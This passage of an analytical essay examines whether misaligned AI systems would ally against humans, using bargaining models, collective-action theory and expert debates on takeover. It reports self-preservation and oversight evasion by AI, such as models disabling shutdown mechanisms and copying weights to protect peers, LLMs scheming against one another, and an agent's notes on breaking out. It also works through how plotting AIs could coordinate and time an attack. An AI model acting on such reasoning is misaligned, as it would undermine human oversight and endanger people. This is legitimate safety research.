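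The analogy holds well for speed. A and B could exchange thousands of proposals while a government prepared one reply. They might also have more to negotiate with each other than with humans. Ruthenis compares a human offer of two extra paperclips with the chance to win a star system from another AI in return for a favour.

But the tribe loses because the rival nation has more to offer, and negotiating quickly would not by itself give B more to offer. The rival nation can make concessions on other matters immediately. While humans control the data centres, B has little to give A until a takeover succeeds, so it can only promise A a share of what they might win, whereas humans could give A something now.

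The tribe also can't stop the two nations from meeting, whereas humans decide which AIs can talk to each other and how much each remembers. One commenter on the essay pointed out that large software systems often handle each request separately and then forget it. An AI used this way might review an intensive-care patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, check a building's structure with no memory of the patient, so it would have little chance to negotiate with anyone. This protects humans only while companies are willing to use AI this way, and an agent that spends days on one project needs memory and often has to work with other systems.

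Finally, humans could avoid haggling by publishing a standing offer to any AI that reports a plot, which an AI could accept in a single message. An aligned AI, if they had one, could also bargain for them at AI speed, as Elara-3 does in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. Slow bargaining is therefore a serious handicap mainly when humans have no capable AI on their side and the terms are too complicated to set in advance.

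### An offer of 80 percent

Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, wrote in July 2025 that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. He was commenting on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which reposted a critique of Kokotajlo's scenario by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

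The commenter GideonF replied that one of the AIs might do better by siding with humans. If three AIs would otherwise split everything equally, humans could offer one of them 80 percent to use their resources against the other two. Ruthenis objected that humans couldn't verify or enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they stopped being useful. If they asked it for tools to check its promise, it would supply tools that didn't really work. Even a mathematical proof wouldn't help, because the AI could exploit bugs in the proof-checking software or predictable mistakes in human thinking.

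Ruthenis gives humans a good reason to distrust the deal, but not a reason for the AI to refuse it. If A expects to cheat humans successfully, it can take the whole prize instead of 80 percent. A might then prefer a deal with humans to one with B, because B could make it keep its promises. Humans would still lose, to one AI instead of three, but this counts against the claim that AIs would choose one another as partners.

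An AI that intends to keep the deal still has to consider whether humans would keep their promise. Suppose A is equally likely to win with humans or with the other AIs as partners. It then prefers a promised 80 percent share from humans to a guaranteed third from the AIs if it thinks humans are more than 42 percent likely to keep their promise. If it thinks the other AIs are only 70 percent likely to keep theirs, the threshold for humans falls to 29 percent.

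Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked why the AIs would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans. A single AI that sided with humans could inform on all the others. He thought AIs would at best communicate as well with each other as with humans, who can make their offers openly. He also argued that humans could make more credible promises because they can use courts they are committed to upholding. An AI that plans to seize power intends to lie and break the law, so its partners have reason to doubt its word. Davidson compared this to revolutionaries who turn on one another after undermining the rule of law.

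Finnveden answered that the AIs would try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. Davidson replied that humans could do the same and that they also have courts, though he granted that AIs might be more willing to set up such arrangements.

Finnveden and Davidson each moved some way towards the other's position. Finnveden agreed that an alliance of AIs was not certain, and said he favoured offering AIs deals. He would also think a joint takeover meaningfully less likely if someone showed that AIs would find it very hard to keep bargaining power afterwards. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might well not be. He added that AIs might have ways of binding themselves that humans didn't know about or would refuse to use. GideonF had claimed only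 that his deal was plausible in some situations, and wasn't sure the one in *AI 2027* was among them. Ruthenis made no concession in the thread.

Their disagreement combines three separate questions: whether an AI could believe a human promise, whether humans could hold an AI to its promise, and whether humans would offer enough for the AI to accept. The answers change as AIs become more capable.

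### Whether an AI could believe a human promise

An AI near human level has good reasons to doubt a deal that humans offer it. Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, notes that the AI's developer controls its training data and everything it sees while it works. A signed contract or the website of a foundation that pays AIs could therefore be fake. Developers also routinely deceive their models to see how they behave. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* compares the result to the boy who cried wolf, since a model may not believe a real offer. Davidson's point about courts is weaker for such an AI, because it can't sue anyone (see *How humans treat AI systems, and shared grievance*).

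Several proposals try to get around this by giving the AI someone other than its developer to trust. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests a foundation whose trustees represent the interests of misaligned AIs. A developer would donate money earmarked for a particular AI, and most of it would stay invested until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* has the developer make its promise to selected people, since courts already enforce contracts with people. The AI would still have to trust that those people will act for it and that the legal system will survive.

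Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes that a company reserve a special pair of tags for statements that it guarantees are true. The company would remove the tags from users' messages and log every use for a quarterly review. It would also save the weights of every model it deploys, so that it could later compensate any model it had deceived. The draft makes an exception for some safety tests. It doesn't settle how the company could change the policy, and a promise that a company can easily withdraw is worth little. The policy would also limit experiments that try to detect misalignment by making false offers to models.

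A simpler solution is to pay the AI immediately, in a form it can check and nobody can take back. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours such payments over long-term promises. It also argues that an AI employed in AI research would need to know accurately how hard it is to deceive a model. The AI could then judge whether faking an offer would have taken humans more resources than honouring it. But developers can tamper with any source of information that current models have, and researchers can already implant plausible false beliefs in them with moderate effort. A company that gets better at deceiving its models may therefore find it harder to bargain with them.

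The best-known trial used Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, let the model object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. However, offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it take its objections directly to Fish. The trial is evidence that a model will sometimes accept an offer from people, but not that payment would win over an AI planning a takeover. *Making deals with AIs* describes another experiment with simple deals for current models, partly meant to help later AIs trust human attempts to cooperate.

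An AI far above human level might find human promises easier to believe, because it could check much more for itself and humans who couldn't resist it would struggle to cheat it. But an AI that strong could also take what humans had offered, so their credibility would no longer give them much bargaining power.

### Whether humans could hold an AI to its promise

How much enforcement humans need depends on what they are trading for. The table adapts distinctions from *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*.

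| What the AI promises | When humans could check | How many copies must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misalignment | Usually at once | One may be enough |
| Useful work, such as safety research | Sometimes at once, often years later | Possibly many |
| Not taking part in a takeover | Mostly afterwards | Nearly all, for a long time |

To break up an alliance of AIs near human level, humans mainly need evidence, which is the easiest of the three to check. If one copy of B shows them a working plan to seize a data centre, they can act on it even if B never keeps another promise. Securing B's good behaviour for the next five years would be much harder, because a deal with one copy of B might not bind the others. Redwood Research suggests delaying part of the payment, which would give B a stake in humans staying in control.

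Humans would also have to judge whether an accusation was true. Finnveden expects that above some level of AI capability, humans probably couldn't tell which AIs were misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. Davidson thinks some evidence would still be easy to understand, such as an AI caught trying to copy its weights out of the company. He concedes that plotters might choose only schemes too complicated for an informer to explain, but notes that this would rule out many of their options. Both could be right, since humans can recognize an attempt to steal weights long after they can no longer evaluate a complex technical proposal.

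Far above human level, enforcement is the main obstacle. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain with an AI that doesn't care about humans. Let *x* be the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before AI. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, and *γ* the loss that humans could inflict on it, as a fraction of the same output. The AI would prefer an agreement that gives humans more than *x* to no agreement only if

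*x* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

If the AI could produce 60 percent of its output without human help and humans could destroy 10 percent, it would concede up to half of all resources. Once it needed no human help, it would concede at most 10 percent. If its output then grew tenfold but the absolute damage humans could do stayed the same, the limit would fall to 1 percent. The AI would therefore have a growing reason to break an agreement that was reasonable for both sides at the start.

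Mohseni concludes that people should build devices to bind AIs while people can still stop the transition to more capable ones. A device built later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Any such device would also have to withstand an AI that might learn to get around it. If another AI enforced the agreement, humans would depend on that AI's goals instead. Most of Mohseni's model treats AIs as a single party, so it leaves out what human help might be worth to one AI in a conflict with another.

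The fourth premise is a comparison, so it also matters how well A could hold B to a promise. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that AIs might deploy agents bound to instructions that others can inspect, which would allow pacts like the one Yudkowsky describes. But the same ability could make conflict worse if each AI locked in a demand that the other couldn't accept. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises the possibility that relations among AIs would instead resemble today's relations among states.

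Current models are not very reliable partners for one another. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) checked 525 promises to send money or products in a simulated market. The AI agents kept 31.5 percent of the promises in emails that the researchers classed as neutral, and 56.9 percent of those in emails classed as misaligned. Only 58 promises were in misaligned emails, but all four models with enough data showed the same difference. This is some evidence that AIs keep their promises more often when they are misbehaving. The agents may also have forgotten many of the promises they broke, rather than broken them deliberately, and better memory would fix that.

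Nor is there good evidence that AIs generally favour other AIs. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had various language models play a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept, or reject it and leave both with nothing. Behaviour varied with the model, the size of the stake and whether the players were human or AI. Developers should therefore measure how each model treats other AIs, though a game about money can't show how a model would choose allies in a takeover.

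### Whether humans would offer enough

An AI near human level might accept modest terms from humans because its alternatives are poor. Redwood Research focuses on AIs with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect more capable successors to replace it. It could sabotage safety work in the hope that a later misaligned AI would reward it, but it can't negotiate with an AI that doesn't exist yet, whereas humans can make it an offer today. It could also negotiate with another misaligned AI that exists today, but that AI is in the same weak position.

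A company could pay an AI in money or computing power without anyone else's agreement. It couldn't promise a share of the world, because it has no authority to bargain for its government, let alone for humanity. One commenter on the taxonomy expected that governments that took AI risk seriously would strongly oppose private negotiations with systems known to be misaligned. In reply to a similar worry, Davidson said that only a few people would have to agree to pay. Finnveden accepted that a large bitcoin wallet might satisfy an AI with modest wants, but thought a few individuals would struggle to grant legal rights that nobody would later revoke.

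Offering more won't always make up for a lack of trust, since very generous promises are harder to believe. If doubling an offer halves A's estimate of the chance of receiving it, A is no more tempted. Small payments avoid this problem. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that AIs would know such payments were cheap for humans, who could build up a long record of making them. But small payments would be enough only for AIs that don't value vast resources much more than modest ones (see *Taking from humans compared with trading with them*).

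Humans might also have good reasons not to pay. The AI's goals could be abhorrent, or a bounty could encourage the behaviour it was meant to expose. Transformer gives the example of offering an AI $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which might lead it to scheme and save the proof to sell.

Finnveden doubted that humans would make an adequate offer to AIs far above human level, even if they could. He put the chance at less than 50 percent, assuming that a credible offer of a large part of all future resources would prevent a takeover. He expected people to neglect many useful precautions, including this one. AIs might also fail to make deals with one another, but he thought developers would keep making them smarter until they succeeded. Davidson largely accepted this.

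Developers may have only a short time to make a deal with an AI that would accept a modest offer. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, a developer might go from not needing to offer an AI anything to being unable to offer enough. In a story that Redwood Research uses to introduce its proposal, an AI that could have accepted a deal in March 2028 never attempts a takeover, but its more capable successor is deployed that December and eventually brings one about. In March, company leaders and governments have seen no major incident, so they are not convinced they need to slow down.

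## Collective action and the problem of who moves first

The fifth premise of the alliance argument is that the AIs could act together without one of them defecting early. Ten AI systems could all want humans out of power and fully trust one another about what comes afterwards, yet never act, because each would be safer if the other nine did the fighting. Economists have studied the same problem among workers, firms and taxpayers.

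### Why a shared interest may not lead to joint action

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group with a common interest won't necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and would gain. His argument concerns collective goods, which a group can't withhold from any of its members once someone has provided them. A member who helps provide such a good gets only part of the benefit, and members who don't help still enjoy it. If one government agency can switch off every data centre, then ending that power is a collective good for AIs. Once the power ended, System B would be just as free of the agency if it had done nothing as if it had risked deletion to help.

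Suppose the AIs are equally strong, and each rates its present position at 1, freedom from human control at 3 and its own destruction at 0. The plot has an 80 percent chance of success if everyone takes part, and proportionally less if only some do. Each participant has a 20 percent chance of being destroyed whatever the outcome, while those who stay out risk nothing. If all take part, each can expect about 2.1, twice the value of its present position. The table shows how many would take part if each considered only its own interest.

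| Number of AIs | How many take part | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 1 | 16% |
| 6 | 1 | 13% |
| 7 or more | None | 0% |

In a group of ten AIs, one that stays out lowers the odds of success by only 8 percentage points and avoids a 20 percent risk of destruction. Every AI can see this, so none of them acts.

Larger groups might still act together if each member would stop contributing if another did. Olson thinks the outcome is indeterminate in groups small enough for members to notice what the others contribute. He quotes the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people could never agree on it.

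Secrecy makes collective action harder for AIs. Redwood Research suggests that an AI too weak to attack might help later ones through sabotage, such as writing insecure software. Such help carries little risk because humans may never notice it, but other AIs may not either. Even three plotting AIs could then have the problem Olson expects in large groups, since none could tell whether the others were contributing.

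Olson's remedy for free riding is a selective incentive, a reward or punishment that depends on what each member did. An alliance of AI systems could share captured chips only with those that took part. Ending humans' ability to shut AIs down would also benefit those that didn't, so free riding is a bigger obstacle to an alliance with that goal than to one formed to seize resources. The threat to exclude bystanders is also fairly credible, because the winners would keep more for themselves by carrying it out.

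Dividing the spoils of a takeover creates a different problem. Olson describes it among firms that agree to keep prices high. A single firm outside the agreement can expand its output and take the whole benefit, so nearly every firm has to join, and any holdout can demand most of the gain in return for joining. An AI outside the alliance could likewise seize chips while the others fought, or threaten to expose them. If one AI can demand half the prize for its cooperation, so can every other AI whose cooperation is essential.

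### When acting pays only if others act

In Olson's problem, an AI prefers to stay out even if everyone else joins. In other cases, it would prefer to join, but only if it could be sure the others would too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) retells. Hunters can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but each may be tempted to chase a passing hare. A share of the deer is better than a hare, but a hunter who stays when the others leave gets nothing.

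Both outcomes are stable, so we can't tell from the story which to expect. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) explain how a little uncertainty can determine which one occurs. In their example, two people decide whether to invest. Investing pays *θ* if the other person also invests and *θ* − 1 if not, and staying out pays nothing. If both know that *θ* is 0.3, they may both invest or both stay out.

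Suppose instead that each has only a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*. Someone whose estimate is below zero will never invest. Someone whose estimate is just above zero faces nearly an even chance that the other's is below zero, and so stays out too. Repeating this reasoning raises the estimate below which no one invests until it reaches one half, and similar reasoning from high estimates lowers the estimate above which everyone invests to the same point. Each person therefore invests only if their estimate is above one half, however small the errors. If *θ* is 0.3 and the errors are small, both will almost certainly stay out, although both would gain if they both invested.

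With many players, each should act as if the proportion of others taking part were equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 percent. If an attack needs nine tenths of all AIs, this rule implies a 10 percent chance that enough will join. An AI should then join only if its gain from success would be more than nine times its loss from failure. If half of the AIs were enough, the gain would only have to exceed the loss. A plot that needs nearly every AI is therefore fragile even when they all want it to succeed.

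Public information can make it easier for AIs to coordinate. Morris and Shin argue that a central bank's announcement may move markets even when it states the obvious, because each trader learns that all the others have heard it. Similarly, if a government announced that it would delete every misaligned AI on 1 March, each AI would learn of the danger and that the others knew of it too. This could give them a shared deadline for a revolt, so humans have a reason to retire models one at a time.

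### How likely everyone is to stay loyal

Suppose the AIs agree on a plot, and each independently stays loyal to it with probability 0.95. The chance that all *n* stay loyal is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 60 percent for ten AIs and 8 percent for fifty. The result also depends on how independent their choices are and how many defections the plot can survive.

| Members | All loyal, independent choices | All loyal, correlated choices | At most one defects, independent choices |
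|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 89% | 99% |
| 4 | 81% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 81% | 91% |
| 50 | 8% | 54% | 28% |

In the correlated column, conditions favour the plot nine times out of ten, and each AI is then 99 percent likely to stay loyal to it. The rest of the time, perhaps because humans have made a good offer, each AI is only 59 percent likely to stay loyal. The average is still 95 percent, but defections cluster together, so more plots have none. AIs trained on similar data with similar methods might well make correlated choices. That would also make the bad cases worse for the plotters, because one good offer could win over several AIs at once.

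A large plot can be more likely than a small one to keep enough members if both can lose the same fraction of them. Fifty AIs that can spare five have a 96 percent chance of keeping enough, compared with 91 percent for ten that can spare one. But this applies only when the lost members simply don't take part. A single member that shows humans convincing evidence may ruin the plot, so the first two columns are a better guide to that risk.

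In late 2026 there are three leading developers and a handful close behind, so a plot among the most capable systems would fall near the top of the table. The sceptical argument from numbers is much weaker there than with fifty AIs. However, even a small plot becomes less likely to hold over time. If each AI has a 95 percent chance of staying loyal to the plot for one month, three AIs have only a 16 percent chance of all staying loyal for a year.

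### Moving too early and waiting too long

An AI that moves first may face humans without allies, and its attack would alert them to the danger from the other AIs. But if it waits, its company may replace it, or a rival may become too strong to resist (see *Balance of power and balance of threat*).

Suppose A expects humans to delete it eventually, so it only has to decide when to attack. The plot's chance of success rises by five percentage points a month, but each month there is a 10 percent chance that A's company replaces it first. When the chance of success is 30 percent, A should wait, because it has a 90 percent chance of still being there next month, and 90 percent of 35 percent is 31.5 percent. Once the chance of success reaches 45 percent, waiting no longer improves A's prospects.

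Suppose A also fears that B will attack early and ruin the plan, which raises the monthly risk to 20 percent. A then does best to attack once the odds reach only 20 percent. B can work this out, so it has reason to attack even earlier, which gives A more to fear. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether a small initial chance of attack could grow this way between two rational players, through a "multiplier" effect as each fears what the other fears.

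AIs that would prefer to wait end up acting early when they are replaced often, their odds of success improve slowly, and each would suffer badly if another moved first. This needn't happen if an attack by one AI is obviously hopeless, because then none of them expects one. It also doesn't happen if the AIs can live tolerably under human control, since they can then drop the plot instead of rushing it. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that developers frequently retrain and replace modern models, so a model that expects to lose its current goals might make a clumsy attempt while it still can.

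A clumsy attack by one AI could spoil the plans of more careful ones. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) named this idea after a player in an online-game video who charges at the monsters before his team is ready. Titotal imagines a thousand AIs plotting against humanity, each estimating how many years it needs to prepare. They actually need ten years, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident AI attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years, or about 7.5 years if there are only ten plotters.

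Each AI in this model has an even chance of underestimating the preparation it needs, so the chance that none of *n* AIs attacks early is one in two to the power *n*. That is one in eight for three AIs and about one in a thousand for ten. In another simulation, companies release the AIs over five years, and later ones need less preparation and estimate it more accurately. The median first attack comes from an early model after 1.7 years, which is 7.6 years too soon. But Titotal found a version in which the AIs win, because the earliest models need a century to prepare and even the overconfident ones are still plotting when much better models arrive.

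Titotal offers these simulations only as illustrations, and they describe lone plotters better than allies. Ten allies could average their estimates, which would cut the standard deviation to about 0.6 years and leave about a 6 percent chance of attacking more than a year early. But they would first have to find one another, and then restrain any AI that disagreed with the average. Titotal accepts that a cartel might form to destroy reckless AIs, but thinks humans might detect it and a member could gain a lot by betraying it. A few irrational AIs could also spoil agreements among rational ones, which couldn't be sure whom they were dealing with.

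The principle would protect humans only if they responded to the failed attack. Titotal expects a strong reaction, noting that the September 11 attacks changed airport security for decades. The essayist Gwern objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so one person will dismiss as a minor bug what another takes as a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "maybe" in *Will there be warning shots?*, and say people must prepare now to make use of any.

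Recent events give Gwern's objection some support. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* discusses the July 2026 hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In a letter to OpenAI that August, US state attorneys general cited reporting of several earlier red flags inside the company, including notes an agent had written telling its successors how to break out of the company's systems.

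A failed attack could also push other AIs into acting. Titotal suggests that the remaining plotters might strike immediately because they expect a crackdown. Because an early attack would be public, the others could coordinate around it without exchanging messages. They would be badly prepared, but humans would have to deal with all of them at the same time.

### Informing on the others

An AI that learns of a plot could report it instead of joining, as Davidson pointed out (see *Whether humans can be parties to a binding deal*). Suppose an AI, A, hears of a plot that has a 60 percent chance of success if nobody reports it, and humans will destroy every participant if it fails. Success is worth 3 to a participant, which gets a share of the chips as well as the end of human control, and 2 to a bystander, which gets only the end of human control. A's present position is worth 1. If A informs,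 it gets 2 if humans reward it and 0 if they delete it. Each of the others keeps the secret with probability 0.95, and the plot is just as likely to succeed without A.

| A's choice | Two other plotters | Nine other plotters |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 1.62 | 1.13 |
| Stay out and say nothing | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| Inform, with a 90% chance of reward | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Inform, with a 60% chance of reward | 1.20 | 1.20 |

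In the larger plot, A is better off keeping quiet than joining, because another system will probably inform humans. Informing is better still if A is more than 69 percent sure that humans would reward it. With only two others involved, that threshold rises to 81 percent.

Informing can also become a race. The more A suspects that the others will inform, the less it can expect to gain from joining the plot. Humans also learn little from a second report, so A has reason to report first. Competition authorities create the same incentive by offering immunity to the first price-fixing firm that confesses. Developers could likewise announce that the first AI to expose a plot will get most of the reward.

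*A very simple model of AI dealmaking* identifies two ways a promised reward could help. It makes cooperation more valuable compared with defiance. It may also work through imitation, because AIs learn from human behaviour and people who have a credible deal usually keep to it, so defiance would depart further from what the AI has learned.

But A might have good reason to stay silent, because reporting the plot may reveal that it was a candidate for membership. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in Transformer, thinks even a successful deal could leave an AI that exposes itself worse off, because its developer might then modify it or decline to deploy it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests telling every AI, aligned or not, to negotiate as if it were misaligned. The talks would then reveal nothing about whether an AI was misaligned unless it accepted a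 deal.

A may also lack proof. A commenter on Redwood Research's proposal warned that an AI might be unable to give sceptics convincing evidence of its own misalignment, and recommended paying something for an admission and more for evidence. A could have the same problem when reporting B, especially if it had seen only hints. And if A thinks the plotters might win anyway, it has to consider what they would do to it for informing.

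The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that environments for artificial agents should let them blow the whistle, and uses a definition of whistleblowing that requires disclosure to an outside body able to put things right. If A can report only through a monitoring system that B runs, the report would go to the plotters.

Some models may be reluctant to act against other AIs. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers told eight models only about their past interactions with another model. Without being asked, all eight took steps to protect the other model from shutdown. They inserted errors into their answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied model weights elsewhere. They did this even for peers they recognized as uncooperative, though more often for cooperative ones, with rates of up to 99 percent. According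 to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human concern for others, have a general aversion to harming other agents, or show something like "AI solidarity".

These results make it unsafe to assume that an AI will report its peers. They are weaker evidence that AIs would form an alliance, since a model that doesn't report a peer may expect nothing in return. An aversion to harming other agents might also extend to people, in which case it would discourage a revolt. An AI that stays silent about a plot, whatever its reason, gives the plotters more time but doesn't make them stronger.

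### Whether AIs would coordinate better than people

The standard reply is that these are all human problems and that AIs would be much better at solving them. In one online discussion, a sceptic examined the usual reasons for expecting this and found each weak.

AIs might merge their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that they act on. But AIs increasingly seem unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so the sceptic thought this hardly more plausible than humans merging theirs. AIs might read each other's code, but without much better tools this would be like two people inspecting each other's brain scans. Similar training might give AIs similar aims, but people resemble one another even more. Finally, one AI might run a copy of another in a simulation to see whether it keeps its promises. The sceptic expected the AI to have as much trouble building a convincing simulation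 as humans do.

One answer was that AIs that were intelligent enough would see how much they could gain by coordinating and find a way round the obstacles, perhaps by learning to interpret each other's networks. That may be true of AIs far above human level, but it assumes they can overcome the obstacles, which is the point in dispute. In another exchange, a commenter expected AIs to want to coordinate because coordination works well in training and so gets reinforced. But developers also train AIs to work with people, so this argument gives no reason to expect AIs to prefer each other as partners.

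Experiments with existing models don't show much basis for trust between them. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) tested language models against one another in strategic games. In one game, every model chose to deceive rather than confess, without being prompted to. In another, where players could send non-binding messages, the models that chose to scheme succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time. If one model can fool another that easily, the second has little reason to rely on what the first tells it. These models are from 2025, though, and better ones may be harder to fool as well as better at deceiving.

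The reply holds only if AIs have several distinct capabilities. To overcome free riding, they would have to notice one another's contributions while hiding them from humans. To escape the uncertainty that Morris and Shin describe, they would need a secret channel that gave them all the same information and let each know that the others had received it. To trust one another's loyalty, they would have to verify one another's goals and control their own copies, since one copy of B could report a plot that the rest supported. To choose the right moment, they would need a reliable estimate of their strength against humanity, which no AI has ever fought.

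Some of these capabilities would help humans too. If A can read B's network well enough to verify its goals, developers with the same tools could discover that B is misaligned before it joins an alliance. The reply is most convincing if AIs acquire such tools well before people do, or keep them secret. That is easier to imagine once AIs do most of the research and people no longer understand the results.

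Another commenter in the sceptic's discussion questioned whether AIs would need to coordinate much, since Cortés and Pizarro conquered large parts of the Americas while also fighting other Spaniards.

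## Whether the main division would run between AIs and humans

Systems A and B are both AIs, but they have different makers, may serve different countries and want different things. The fourth premise, that AIs would prefer one another to humans as partners, assumes that both being AIs would matter more than these differences. In a conflict over power, A could choose its side on at least five grounds.

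| Line of conflict | Who would be on A's side | What makes the line easy to see |
|---|---|---|
| AIs against humans | B and every other AI | Every party knows which it is |
| Company against company | A's developer, its staff and its customers | Contracts and separate data centres |
| Country against country | A's government, its army and other AIs there | Borders, laws and armies that already exist |
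| Ideology against ideology | People and AIs with the same view on, say, how fast AI should advance | Public argument |
| Goal against goal | Anyone who gains from more ratings | Very little, because misaligned AIs hide their goals |

The alliance argument depends on a sixth dividing line, with misaligned AIs on one side and humans and aligned AIs on the other. A can easily tell that B is an AI, but not that B is misaligned. If A treated every AI as a likely ally, it might describe its plan to an aligned AI, which would report it.

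### Lines that everyone expects

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea of focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City with no agreed place or time and no way to communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station was no better for meeting than many other places, but each person expected the other to think of it.

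People trying to coordinate can settle on an obvious choice, or focal point, even when another choice would suit them better. In one of Schelling's games, two players won money only if both called the same side of a coin. Heads paid the first player $3 and the second $2, and tails paid the reverse. Of 22 people in the second role, 15 still called heads. An AI might similarly join a bloc of AIs that offered it poor terms because it expected the others to join.

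Schelling also thought that parties settle more easily on differences in kind than on differences in degree. Enemies can agree without communicating to use no poison gas, but they would find it hard to agree that way to use only a little. This favours the line between AIs and humans over a line between more and less capable systems, which could fall anywhere. But nationality is also a difference in kind, and governments have already built armies and treaties around it.

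Focal points help only parties that already want to coordinate, as the people in Schelling's puzzle wanted to meet. A and B would first need a reason to fight humans together, and the obvious division between AIs and humans isn't one. That division matters more once AIs expect some coalition to win and each is trying to guess which.

### Divisions that cut across one another

Political scientists call two divisions cross-cutting when people on the same side of one are often on opposite sides of the other. In a country with rich and poor Catholics and rich and poor Protestants, for example, two workers who disagree about church schools may need each other's votes on wages, so each has a reason not to treat the other as an enemy. If all the poor were Catholic and all the rich were Protestant, the same people would be opponents on both issues, and their conflicts would probably be more bitter.

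Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor, in *The Analysis of Political Cleavages* (1970), measured how much two divisions cross-cut as the share of all pairs who are on the same side of one division and on opposite sides of the other. Suppose the parties are an American developer, its AI system A, a Chinese developer and its AI system B. Four of the six possible pairs count as cross-cutting. The two systems are both AIs but serve different countries, and the two developers are both human but serve different countries. Each system also serves the same country as its developer, but one is an AI and the other is human. The share would be zero if all the AIs were in one country and all the humans were in the other.

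A and B would therefore be allies in a dispute over whether governments may switch off any AI they like, but opponents in one over which country gets the next shipment of chips. If A needs its developer's help to get those chips, it has some reason not to betray the developer over the off switch.

How different two groups are may have little to do with whether they become opponents. The Chewas and the Tumbukas live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi. In a 2004 article, the political scientist Daniel Posner reported that the two peoples were political adversaries in Malawi and allies in Zambia, although their cultural differences were the same in both countries. He argued that each group was large enough in Malawi to be a useful base for winning power, but too small in Zambia, where politicians appealed to both as easterners. By the same logic, the difference between AIs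 and humans could remain unimportant for years and become the main division once a bloc of AIs was large enough to win (see *Winning coalitions and the bargaining value of a weak player*).

Cross-cutting divisions offer less protection when one issue outweighs all the others. A might agree with its developer on nine issues out of ten and still revolt if the tenth is whether the developer deletes it. A's ties to its country may also be weak. A soldier has a home and family to defend, whereas A may be American only because its chips and developer are. If a copy of A escaped to a server in another country, it would have much less reason to care which side got the next shipment.

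### Hanson and Kokotajlo on horses and Atlantis

Robin Hanson doubts that AIs would form a bloc. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he expects AIs to help and harm people mainly through the relations in which people already help and harm one another, such as those between employer and employee or between armies. Competition limits the harm, because a worker can find another employer and an army has to consider the others that might oppose it. AIs would likewise face competition from other AIs, and humans would have AI advisers. Some AIs might seize the firms or armies they ran, but Hanson points out that owners and governments already guard against coups, and that one owner's loss of control seldom threatens the others much.

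Hanson finds it implausible that all AIs would merge into a single system to escape these checks. But an alliance requires less than a merger, and Kokotajlo defended the idea of a coalition in LessWrong comments on the post. He argued that AIs will probably differ systematically from humans in what they want, even if they also differ from one another, and that this makes all the AIs ganging up on the humans a natural "Schelling point", or focal point.

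Kokotajlo also considered the alternative, in which all the AIs but one might join humans against the one left out. The winners would then have to decide whom to exclude next. He argued that as AIs grow stronger, humans eventually become more of a liability than an asset to their own side. A faction without human partners wouldn't have to avoid harming humans in a war, and one that wanted human support could get it more easily by lying. He expected each AI faction to have some human "patsies" at first, and the AIs to dispose of these humans after settling the conflict among themselves.

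His historical model is colonialism. European powers fought one another constantly but still divided much of the world between them, and he cites the Opium Wars and the Boxer Rebellion as examples. The Boxer Rebellion supports him less than it seems to, because the eight powers that sent troops to China in 1900 were not all European, and Japan sent the largest contingent. The powers shared military strength and interests in China, but within four years Japan and Russia were at war. If AIs followed this precedent, the strong would combine against the weak. That would still be bad for most humans, but weaker AIs could also be victims, and a government with a powerful, loyal AI could be on the winning side.

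Hanson says in *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, on LessWrong, that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo had mentioned horses as one of the groups that humans ganged up on. Hanson objected that horses are terrible at coordination compared with humans, and that horses didn't build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human started out serving a particular horse.

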